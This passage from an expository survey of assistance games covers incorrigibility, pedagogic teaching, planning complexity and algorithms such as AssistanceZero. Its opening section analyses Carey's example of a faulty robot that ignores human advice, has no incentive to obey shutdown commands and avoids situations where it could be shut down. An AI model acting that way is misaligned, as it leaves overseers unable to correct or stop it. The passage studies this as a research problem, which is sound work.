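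*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of such an error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In one case out of ten, a programming mistake has reversed a sign, so the robot's formula for the risky action is 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth at least 2 and takes it regardless of the human's advice. In 5 per cent of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the result is −50. This contributes −2.5 to the average, and no policy for the human can make up for it.

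Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. The robot's formula makes the risky action look better whatever it learns about θ, so the problem isn't that the robot has become too certain about θ. The theorem on deference assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct, so it doesn't cover this robot.

Carey then considers a robot with a built-in rule to obey shutdown commands. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. This yields 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But the improvement disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the human can give the command, because the faulty robot expects to gain by avoiding them. Giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing does not reliably solve this problem.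 In Carey's examples, it works if avoiding the command slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

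## How does the human act when she knows the robot is learning?

A human who knows that the robot is learning from her may accept a slightly lower reward now so that the robot does much better later. A robot that expects her to do this can learn more from what it sees.

### When one of each beats two staples

In the office-supplies example, the human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ, her preference for paperclips, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare her best behaviour with that of an "expert", who maximises the reward from her own turn and ignores the robot. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5.

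A robot that expects an expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

Now suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples earn 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, and the robot's 90 staples earn 45.9, for a total of 46.92. One of each earns 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which earns 50, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

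Making two staples leads to a total reward of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 whatever θ is. One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554), so she should make one of each when θ is between these values. If she follows this rule, the robot's responses are still the best ones, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair of strategies as the optimal equilibrium of the game.

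The example proves the paper's Theorem 3, which concerns games with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase. In some of these games, if the robot plays its best response to an expert, the human's best response is to stop acting like an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes an expert, so a human who understands such a robot has a reason to violate that assumption. The theorem does not establish how much she gains, but one can calculate it for the office-supplies game.

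| When the human makes one of each | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Only at θ = 0.5 (expert) | 69.00 |
| θ from 41/92 to 51/92 (equilibrium) | 69.27 |
| θ from 1/3 to 2/3 | 68.11 |
| Expert, but the robot knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Teaching raises the pair's average reward by less than half a per cent, because θ seldom falls in the range where teaching helps. Even so, it recovers nearly all the reward they lose because the robot doesn't know θ. The human teaches too much if she makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. The pair then do worse than with an expert, because the robot often makes a mixed batch when she has a clear preference.

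Teaching the robot can lower her total reward. If θ is 0.445, a mixed batch from the robot would be worth 0.05 more than 90 staples, but to teach the robot to make it, she would have to make one of each herself, which would lower the reward from her own items by 0.11. She therefore makes two staples and lets the robot choose the slightly worse batch.

### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger simulated game, in which a robot moves around a grid. For the first half of the game, the human steers and the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and moves by itself. The reward for a square depends on how close it is to certain points that both players know, and θ gives each point a weight between −1 and 1. Some games had 3 of these points and others had 10.

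The robot estimated the weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes people usually, but not always, choose paths with high rewards. The simulated expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there. In one example, the robot learned little except where the best spot was.

The simulated teacher knew how the robot learned, so she calculated how much time, on average, it would expect someone with her θ to spend near each point. She then chose a path by weighing the reward along it against how far its time near each point differed from those averages. In the same example, her path visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate came much closer to the truth.

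Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran each version with 500 random values of θ. Their main measure was regret, the difference between the reward the robot would have received if it had known θ and the reward it received by acting on its estimate. Regret was significantly lower with the teacher than with the expert (p < 0.0001), whether there were 3 points or 10. The teacher also did better on two measures of how closely the robot's estimate matched the true reward. Her advantage on those measures was larger with 3 points, which suggests fewer weights are easier to teach.

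Regret also depended on how much noise the robot expected in the teacher's behaviour, and was lowest when it expected a moderate amount. A robot that expects purely random behaviour learns nothing from any path. If the robot expects perfect behaviour, the teacher cannot show it which value of θ is hers among the many that have the same best path. When the robot expects moderate noise, it expects different mixtures of paths for different values of θ, so the teacher can imitate the mixture that fits her own θ.

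Both players in this experiment were programs, so it shows how much a teacher can achieve if she knows the robot's algorithm, but not that people teach this way. The robot did not know that anyone was teaching it, so the whole improvement came from the human's choice of path.

### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that expects the human to teach it. The paper calls a human "pedagogic" if she considers how her actions will affect the robot's belief, and a robot "pragmatic" if it interprets her actions assuming that she does. A robot that assumes she ignores its learning is "literal". The terms come from research on teaching and language, in which a pragmatic listener asks why a speaker chose these words and not others.

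Because the human's best action and the robot's best interpretation depend on each other, Fisac and colleagues look for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other, and find them by working backward from the last round. They also allow for human error. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses each action with probability

π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).

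Here Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action, including the effect of the robot's new belief on its later behaviour. The number β measures how reliably the human picks the better action. If two actions differ in value by 1, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 99 per cent of the time with β = 5. The formula includes aᴿ because she sees the robot's move before she makes her own. The robot uses this formula to model the human when it updates its belief.

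In one example, the human wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. Salad needs spinach and soup must not have any. In the second round she does nothing. The pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it concludes that she wants soup and they finish the meal. The literal robot assumes that she acts as though the robot already knew the recipe, so her pause is weak evidence, presumably because she might be leaving the spinach to the robot. It fails to work out what she wants. The human's actions are the same in both cases, so the improvement here comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

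Fisac and colleagues then simulated a version with four recipes, each equally likely at the start. They paired a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot, and a human who ignores the robot's learning with a literal robot. The table gives the percentage of meals each pair completed correctly.

| How reliable the human is | Ordinary human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
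| β = 1 | 24 | 29 |
| β = 2.5 | 38 | 70 |
| β = 5 | 46 | 97 |
| Perfectly rational | 71 | 100 |

Teaching barely helps a very erratic human, since the robot can hardly tell her signals from her mistakes. But a fairly reliable human (β = 5) who teaches succeeds far more often than a perfectly rational human who does not.

### Saying "sandwich" by doing nothing

Malik and colleagues used an update that avoids listing decision rules, which let them solve larger cooking games and examine how the human behaves in them. In the game with two recipes, a sandwich and tomato soup, the robot starts by preparing meat. A human who ignores the robot's learning picks at random between meat and bread if she wants a sandwich, and among all three ingredients if she wants soup. She therefore prepares bread with probability 1/2 if she wants a sandwich and 1/3 if she wants soup, so seeing her prepare bread raises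 the robot's belief that she wants a sandwich only from 0.5 to 0.6.

In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone. Malik and colleagues explain that preparing any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot, whereas a robot that expects tomatoes from a soup lover can interpret the pause as "sandwich". The pause need not delay the meal, because the meat is ready and the two players can each add one of the two units of bread in the next round. Preparing bread would also work if the robot were certain that a soup lover would have chosen tomatoes, so the players may have more than one good way to signal which meal she wants.

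In Malik and colleagues' simulations with three ingredients, the optimal pair always prepared the right meal, while the pair with a literal robot failed up to half the time. They then used four recipes and varied both how the human behaved and what kind of human the robot had trained with. When the human taught, the pair succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, whether she was perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. When she did not teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was perfectly rational and about 40 per cent if she was Boltzmann-rational. A follow-up with more kinds of human error, including a habit of waiting too often, gave similar results.

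Malik and colleagues also tried the cooking game with 12 people, in what they call a "very preliminary" pilot study. Each participant played with a virtual pragmatic robot and a virtual literal one, once each with two, three, four and five recipes. Averaged over the games, the pragmatic robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The pragmatic robot did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with two, three or four. Ten participants preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

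The result for five recipes rests on only 12 games with each robot. Ten of the participants were men, ten had technical backgrounds, and all were between 18 and 25. The experimenters also told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", and this may have influenced their ratings.

Many participants reported acting much the same with both robots, and one said that she always tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without being prompted, at least in a game that lasts two rounds. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether people would continue to do so over a longer task.

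### What a literal robot cannot learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a literal robot can ignore a human's corrections even when, unlike Carey's faulty robot, it has the right reward formula. Their example is a building game in which the human and the robot take turns placing four blocks. The human has placed the first block, and the robot has put the second on top of it. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot sees where she places the third block before it places the last one. Each correct placement earns 1 and each wrong one costs 1.

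If she wants the wide shape, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape and ignores the robot's learning, the side and the top are equally good, so she picks each half the time. Let b be the robot's initial belief in the wide shape. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's belief becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is the highest the robot's belief in the wide shape can go, because no placement gives stronger evidence for that shape. With b = 0.25, for example, the belief can rise only to 0.4. Making the human more rational doesn't help, since the robot already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

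The robot places its block at the side only if its belief in the wide shape is above 0.5, and the ceiling on that belief is below 0.5 whenever b is below 1/3. Suppose b is below 1/3 and she wants the wide shape. The robot puts the last block on top if she places hers at the side, and at the side if she places hers on top, so they build the tall shape either way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible here, though only in the short term. The difficulty also depends on the human having no other way to communicate, since a spoken "no" would solve it.

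The robot's belief is similarly limited when the same action is best for several goals. If the action is one of k equally good actions for the true goal and one of m for a single rival, a literal robot that starts with belief b in the true goal can raise it to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from the action.

### Four levels of reasoning

The robot can overcome the ceiling by reasoning about a human who anticipates the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this up in four levels:

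- H0 is a human who acts as if she were alone.
- R1 is the literal robot, which assumes that the human is H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic human who predicts how R1 will respond to each of her actions.
- R3 is the pragmatic robot, which assumes that the human is H2.

Only R3 is a real robot. It simulates the other three in order to interpret what the real human does.

With b = 0.25, R1 assigns probability 0.4 to the wide shape after seeing a block at the side, so it values a side placement at 0.8 and a top placement at 1.2. If R1 always took the higher-valued action, it would put its block on top and the pair would build the tall shape whatever H2 did, so she would have no reason to prefer either placement. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by making R1 slightly unreliable. If R1 is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it places its block at the side about 40 per cent of the time after she has done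 so. After she places hers on top, R1 is certain that she wants the tall shape and places its own block wrongly only 12 per cent of the time. H2's expected rewards are then as follows.

| What H2 wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

H2 places her block at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. She avoids the side when she wants the tall shape because a block there might lead R1 to infer that she wants the wide one. R3 accounts for this, so after seeing a single block at the side, it concludes that she wants the wide shape and places its own block next to hers. The players do not need to agree on this code beforehand because it follows from the task.

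If the human is perfectly rational in this sense, she can correct R3 from any initial belief strictly between 0 and 1. A less reliable human's code is less clear. By the same formulas, when b = 0.25, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape to about 0.86 if her β is 5, but only to about 0.40 if it is 1, which is no higher than the literal robot's ceiling. The problem is much worse when the initial belief is extreme. When b = 0.01, H2's two placements differ in value by only 0.017 if she wants the tall shape, and her β would have to be about 270 before R3 favoured the wide shape. Nobody is that consistent, so a robot that starts out nearly certain of the wrong shape would still be hard to correct in practice.

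R3 also relies on her using the code. A person who wants the tall shape but isn't thinking about the robot will place her block at the side half the time, and R3 will then build the wrong shape. Hadfield-Menell found a similar weakness in a game where the human does not yet know which of several options is best. There, a human who uses her actions purely as signals can help the robot learn as well as possible, but the pair can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals incorrectly.

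### When one round is enough

H2 and R3 need not be an optimal pair, and H2's best response to R3 might be to change her behaviour again. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the pair are optimal if the game is "action-separable". This requires that no action of H2's is best for more than one goal. It also requires that, for each goal, her signal followed by the right response from the robot earns as much reward as the pair could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start.

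If the human's first action reveals the goal to the robot, and signalling this way does not reduce the reward, the pair earn as much as a fully informed team. No pair of policies can earn more than that, so neither player can gain by changing policy. The building game meets both conditions, since the pair always complete the right shape and earn the maximum reward of 2.

The requirement that goals have separate actions is strict, since the human needs at least as many actions as goals. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) criticises Fisac and colleagues' approach on related grounds, because choosing the most favourable action for each goal does not guarantee that different goals get different actions, so the robot may be unable to tell some goals apart. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm reports that the game is not action-separable if two goals share an action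 or if a signal would lower the reward.

The office-supplies game fails on both counts. The human has three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 making one of each reduces her reward by 0.02. The building game is also Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's only test, and it is much simpler than most tasks a robot might help with. They simulated the choice between the two shapes for a range of initial beliefs and levels of human reliability, without human participants. They leave to future work games in which an action narrows down the goals without identifying one, as the guest's first raised hand does when she may want any of four drinks.

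## How hard is the problem, and which structure makes it easier?

Unless a single action can reveal the human's goal without reducing the reward, the players have to search for policies that work well over several rounds. This search takes a lot of computation for three reasons. The POMDP has a separate hidden state for every pair of world state and reward parameter θ. The robot's belief can take a continuous range of values, so a program cannot store one action for each belief. And if the human and robot choose their policies together, the coordinator's set of instructions grows exponentially with the number of values of θ.

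Exact algorithms deal with the continuous range of beliefs by working with plans. The best achievable reward at any belief is the height of the highest α-vector there, so an algorithm can list the plans, calculate their α-vectors and discard the plans that are never highest. The difficulty is that there are so many plans. A plan for one round is a single action. A plan for t rounds is an action plus a plan for the remaining t − 1 rounds after each possible observation. With |A| actions and |O| observations, the number of plans is therefore

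N(t) = |A| · N(t − 1)^|O|.

With three actions and three observations, there are 3 plans for one round, 81 for two, 1,594,323 for three and about 12 billion billion for four. More hidden states make each α-vector longer, and the coordinator's instructions increase the number of actions, |A|.

### The worst case

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with a finite number of rounds is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that the hardest of these problems need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Solving an MDP takes only polynomial time. General Dec-POMDPs are harder than POMDPs, since they are NEXP-complete.

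Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal POMDP policy with polynomial time and memory, even if its designers had unlimited time to prepare. So in general, a powerful computer probably cannot work out an optimal policy in advance and give the robot a small, fast program that carries it out.

If the agent gets no observations, the problem is NP-complete, so one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The agent's plan is then a single list of actions, whereas with observations it needs a response to everything it might see. Limiting the search to policies with a short description helps somewhat, but according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, even calculating the expected reward of one such policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

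### Hidden goals

Fern and Tadepalli prove that seeing the world state and knowing that θ never changes do not make the robot's problem easier in the worst case. Even if the robot also knows the person's policy and every action has a predictable effect, deciding whether it can earn a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. For ordinary POMDPs with predictable effects, the same question is only NP-complete, as Fern and colleagues point out in their 2014 article. The hidden-goal problem is harder because the person may act at random even when the effects of actions are predictable.

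The proof turns logical formulas into assistance problems. For example, one formula says that for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y), where x and y are each true or false. The two bracketed conditions are the possible goals, and the person secretly picks one. She sets x by tossing a coin, the assistant sets y, and the assistant earns 1 if her condition is true. An assistant that always makes y the opposite of x satisfies both conditions, so it always earns 1. With more variables, the person and the assistant take turns setting them in the same way. The assistant can average 1 exactly when the formula is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

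The human in this proof gives no useful evidence of her goal until it is too late to help her. Fern and Tadepalli call problems like this "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones. A human who chose her policy together with the robot would have a reason to signal her goal, so the proof does not show how hard the game is with such a human.

### When short-sighted help is nearly optimal

Fern and Tadepalli also define an easier class of problems, called helper action MDPs. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers help with one action, for example by opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. If that action is good for her goal, she takes it and the pair earns a reward of 1. Otherwise she ignores the offer and does what she would have done anyway, without penalty.

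The assistant for this setting is myopic, meaning it considers only the next step. It keeps a list of the goals that the human's actions have not ruled out. It then offers help with the action that is acceptable for the largest share of these goals, weighted by prior probability.

Suppose the assistant offers help with action a and the human takes action c instead. The goals that remain possible are those for which c is acceptable and a is not. Their total probability is no more than that of the goals for which a is acceptable, because otherwise the assistant would have offered c. It is also no more than that of the goals for which a is not acceptable, because the remaining goals are all in that group. One of these two groups has at most half of the total probability, so every rejected offer at least halves the prior probability of the goals that remain possible.

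The true goal always stays on the list. If its prior probability is 1/8, she can reject at most three offers, because a fourth would leave goals with a total probability of at most 1/16. Averaged over all goals, the number of rejected offers is at most

Σ P(g) · log₂(1/P(g)), summed over the goals g,

which is the entropy of the prior. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the entropy is 10, so the assistant makes at most ten unsuccessful offers however long the session lasts. An assistant that knew the goal would make none. Fern and Tadepalli also construct a problem in which every assistant averages at least half of log₂ of the number of goals, or five for 1,024 goals, so no method could have a much better general guarantee. If the assistant doesn't know the prior, it can treat all goals as equally likely and still never exceed ten.

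Finding the optimal policy for these problems is still PSPACE-complete when the environment is random. The myopic assistant avoids that calculation and performs nearly as well as the optimal policy. It is exactly optimal if, for each goal, the person considers only one action acceptable in each state. Her action is then the same whatever the assistant offers, so the assistant cannot learn more by making a less promising offer.

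The tea-or-coffee problem falls outside this class, because serving the wrong drink carries a penalty of 10 and the guest gives no evidence unless the robot asks. For general hidden-goal problems, Fern and colleagues combined a myopic rule with an optional search a few steps ahead. In their experiments, the search improved performance slightly but took much more computation. They did not test assistants that can ask questions, but expected a little search to be enough for them.

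### Replacing decision rules with a maximum

In the problems that Fern and Tadepalli study, the human's policy is given. If the human instead chooses her policy together with the robot, the coordinator has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules to consider for each robot action. Malik and colleagues show that, because the human knows θ, an algorithm can find the best rule without listing them all.

Split the robot's plan σ into its current action, aᴿ, and the later plan v(aᴴ) that it follows after seeing her take action aᴴ. Value iteration, the standard exact method, works backward from the last round. By the time it considers σ, it has already calculated the α-vectors of all the later plans. Let α(s, θ; σ) be the expected reward from plan σ when the world state is s and the human's parameter is θ. The value of each of her actions is then

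Q(s, θ, aᴴ; σ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α(s′, θ; v(aᴴ)), summed over s′.

Everything on the right is known to a human who knows θ and the robot's plan. If she is rational, she takes the action with the highest value, so

α(s, θ; σ) = max over aᴴ of Q(s, θ, aᴴ; σ).

This is the modified Bellman update, apart from a small change of notation to let the reward depend on the players' actions. (A Bellman update calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.)

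Suppose the robot in the hand-raising game plans to wait, then serve tea if the guest raises her left hand and coffee if she raises her right. The ordinary update treats each of the guest's four decision rules as a separate option.

| Guest's decision rule | Value if she wants tea | Value if she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 | −11 |
| Always right | −11 | 9 |
| Left for tea, right for coffee | 9 | 9 |
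| Right for tea, left for coffee | −11 | −11 |

The modified update takes the larger of 9 and −11 for a guest who wants tea, and does the same for a guest who wants coffee. This gives (9, 9), the α-vector of the best rule, without evaluating the other three rules.

This shortcut is safe because a plan's value at any belief is a weighted average of the entries in its α-vector. Choosing the best action separately for each θ makes every entry as large as possible, so no other decision rule can do better at any belief. The algorithm also evaluates every way the robot might respond to her actions, since each is a different plan σ. It would evaluate the plan with the opposite code separately, and that plan is also worth (9, 9).

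The modified update recalculates the human's behaviour for each robot plan, so it doesn't need a human model fixed in advance. It reduces the number of actions the algorithm has to search from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|. With four human actions and ten values of θ, the algorithm calculates 40 action values for each plan and world state, while the coordinator would have to consider 1,048,576 decision rules for the human.

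Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory needed for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. They describe exact POMDP algorithms as exponential in the number of actions, but their proof uses the more precise statement that the time for one step is proportional to the number of actions. The exponential growth comes from the number of decision rules and compounds over the rounds.

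### A human who makes mistakes

For a Boltzmann-rational human, the maximum becomes an average over her possible actions:

α(s, θ; σ) = Σ π(aᴴ) · Q(s, θ, aᴴ; σ),

where the Boltzmann formula with reliability β turns these values of Q into the probabilities π(aᴴ).

If β is 0.1 in the hand-raising game, the guest raises the correct hand 88 per cent of the time, and the plan is worth about 6.6 instead of 9. Malik and colleagues point out that other models of error can also be used, as long as the probability of each action depends only on the values of her actions. For example, she could take the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise act at random.

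The proof of optimality covers only a perfectly rational human, and one step of it fails for a Boltzmann-rational one. Value iteration discards later plans that are never the best, which is safe only if a better later plan cannot make the whole plan worse. But if the robot could respond to the guest raising the wrong hand in a way that made the total −1 instead of −11, she would have less reason to be careful. With β = 0.1, she would raise the correct hand only 73 per cent of the time, and the average reward would fall from 6.6 to 6.3. The best plan the robot could commit to may therefore include a poor response to mistakes, which value iteration would already have discarded.

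### How much time the update saves

Malik and colleagues timed both updates on cooking games with two ingredients and different numbers of recipes. Each player can prepare either ingredient or do nothing, so each has three actions.

| Recipes | Standard update (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.219 |
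| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.307 |

The modified update is about 63 times as fast as the standard method with two recipes and about 3,550 times as fast with three. With four, the standard method used up all 16 gigabytes of the computer's memory.

Counting the possible plans helps explain why. In a two-round game, the coordinator has 27 possible instructions with two recipes, 81 with three and 243 with four. A plan contains one instruction for the first round and one for each of the three possible observations, so the number of plans is the fourth power of these numbers, or 531,441, about 43 million and about 3.5 billion. Going from two recipes to three multiplies the number of plans by 81, close to the 89-fold increase in time. With four recipes, 16 gigabytes would leave less than five bytes per plan. With the modified update, there are 81 plans regardless of the number of recipes, and only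 the α-vectors get longer.

Both methods scaled much worse with the number of ingredients than with the number of recipes, because extra ingredients give the robot more actions and more possible observations. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

### Approximate solutions

Larger games need approximate algorithms, which can also use the modified update in place of the standard one. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), for example, keeps only the best plan it finds for each belief in a limited set. It simulates the game to find other beliefs the robot might reach, and adds some of them to the set.

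Malik and colleagues prove that the error of their version is at most

(Rmax − Rmin) · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest rewards and ε is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest belief in the set. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the differences between their probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the error can be up to 400 times ε. To guarantee an error below 0.1, ε has to be below 0.00025, which takes about 4,000 evenly spaced beliefs for each world state if θ has two values, and millions if it has three.

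In practice, PBVI can do well with far fewer. Given an hour for each cooking game, the modified version reached the highest possible value, 0.9025, with five, six and seven ingredients, while the standard version scored 0 with five ingredients.

Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP) simulates many continuations of the game from the robot's current situation, rather than covering the range of beliefs. Each simulation starts by drawing a hidden state from the belief. The results form a tree of possible actions and observations, with an average reward at each branch. The algorithm mostly explores actions that have done well so far, but also explores those it has seldom used. This works with a very large number of states, but a large number of actions gives the tree too many branches.

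In Malik and colleagues' version, the tree branches only on the robot's and the human's actions, and there are no decision rules. For each human action, the program keeps a separate average reward for every θ. The simulated human chooses according to the averages for her own θ, and her choices approach the correct ones with more simulations. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 simulations, this version achieved an average value of 0.631, compared with 0.429 for ordinary POMCP and 0.511 for a variant designed for teams whose members see each other's behaviour. The results varied a lot (the reported spreads were 0.221, 0.183 and 0.124), so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The difference was clearer in the largest games, with six and seven ingredients, which only the modified version solved within 30,000 simulations.

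### Using the part of the state the robot can see

The modified update does not reduce the number of hidden states, but the robot can see the world state, which helps with this. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues, 2010) separates the state into a part the robot can see and a part it cannot. The robot then needs a probability distribution over only the hidden part, and the algorithm keeps a separate set of α-vectors for each value of the visible part.

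In the kitchen with 20 world states and 3 values of θ, an ordinary α-vector has 60 entries. For a known world state, the program needs only 3 of them. This makes calculating a new α-vector faster by a factor of 20, the number of world states. Plans are also easier to discard, because a plan only has to be inferior in the current world state, not in all of them.

One of Ong and colleagues' test problems closely resembles a search for θ. A rover knows its own position and where the rocks are, but it doesn't know which rocks have scientific value. The rocks' values never change, and they determine the rover's reward. With 8 rocks, there are 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. A leading point-based algorithm took 1,061 seconds to find a good policy when it treated the whole state as hidden, and 160 seconds when it separated the known position from the unknown rock values. In a game of tag on a map with 55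 positions, where the robot can see itself but usually not its target, the same kind of separation cut the time from 736 seconds to 19.

The separation can slow planning if the same plans are useful in many different world states. An ordinary α-vector covers all of these states at once, but the separated version must find the plan again for each one. Ong and colleagues expect this to be unusual in complex systems. Malik and colleagues note that every assistance game has both visible and hidden parts, and that an algorithm can combine the separation with their own update.

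### A guarantee in polynomial time

The modified update makes exact solutions much faster to compute, but it does not make them possible in polynomial time. For their many-round game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best fixed pair's reward. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. This would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm, which most researchers doubt.

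This analysis, like that of Malik and colleagues, starts from the fact that once the assistant's response to each human action is fixed, a human who knows her preference can choose the action that leads to the best result. The search therefore only has to cover the assistant's policies. With four actions for each player and ten preferences, there are about 268 million pairs of policies but only 4⁴ = 256 assistant policies. The number of assistant policies still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, so a further idea is needed.

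Suppose a guest has one of six equally likely preferences and can raise either hand. The robot has three trays of food. The first suits preferences 1, 2 and 3, the second suits 4, 5 and 6, and the third suits 1, 2, 4 and 5. The robot assigns a tray to each hand, and the guest raises the hand that brings her a suitable tray, if there is one. The best choice is the first and second trays, which together suit all six preferences. A robot that adds one tray at a time, always choosing the one that suits the most additional preferences, picks the third tray first. Whichever tray it adds next, the pair suits only five preferences.

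Choosing one tray at a time gets the robot more than half of the best possible result, because the trays have diminishing returns. A tray adds less when the robot already has others that suit the same guests, a property called submodularity. With k interchangeable signals, adding the best k trays would close the gap between the robot's current result and the best one, so at least one of those trays closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k choices, the robot has at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best result. This is 75 per cent for two signals and 65 per cent for ten, and it falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as k grows.

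Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that assistance in their game has diminishing returns in general, including when the human's actions bring different rewards of their own. Their method is more elaborate than adding one response at a time, because the players must learn over many rounds without knowing in advance which preferences will come up.

Planning is easier in the repeated game than in the 2016 game. The assistant sees its rewards, so it can learn which responses work without a model of the human. Its policy depends only on the human's latest action, so it does not need to plan over beliefs about a fixed θ. The human's preference may change between rounds, but the sequence of preferences cannot depend on how the players behave. The 63 per cent guarantee does not extend to the 2016 game, where the robot can use what it learns about θ in every later round and therefore has to plan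 ahead.

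## Can it be done when there are too many possible preferences to list?

In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, θ can be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans, too many for an explicit belief or an α-vector to be practical. Their program, AssistanceZero, instead trains a neural network to estimate the quantities that a planner would calculate from the belief. Assistants that communicate in ordinary language face a similar problem, because nobody can list everything a user might want. Several recent systems keep a short list of guesses and revise it during the conversation.

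### The building game

The game takes place on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. At every step, the human and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives each player more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. A game can last 1,500 steps.

Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the current grid into the planned house. The reward for a step is d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ), so a correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, but the accompanying text gives +1 for a correct block.)

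Suppose the assistant places stone in an empty location, and the plan has stone there with probability p. The expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive if p is above 0.5. You can calculate this from p alone, without the probability of any complete house. With ten possibilities for each of 1,100 locations, 11,000 probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of any single action.

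These probabilities leave out how the locations are related. If a wall is equally likely to be three or four blocks high, every location in the fourth row has a probability of 0.5, but the probabilities don't show that the row is either all there or all missing. The assistant doesn't need that information to calculate the expected reward for the next block, but it matters a great deal for what the assistant should conclude when the human places or breaks a block.

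### What stands in for the belief

AssistanceZero's network reads the history of states and actions and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each kind of block at each location of the plan
- a probability for each action the human might take next
- a probability for each assistant action, which guides the search toward promising ones
- an estimate of the total reward still to come

The first output replaces the belief in the formula for an action's expected reward, and the second replaces the formula for what the robot will see next. When something new happens, the program adds it to the history and the network makes new predictions, with no step that corresponds directly to Bayes' rule. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Strictly speaking, this memory stands in for the belief, and the predicted plan is a readable part of it.

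The memory can also hold the relations between locations, which the 11,000 probabilities omit. In one game, the assistant built the walls too tall. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

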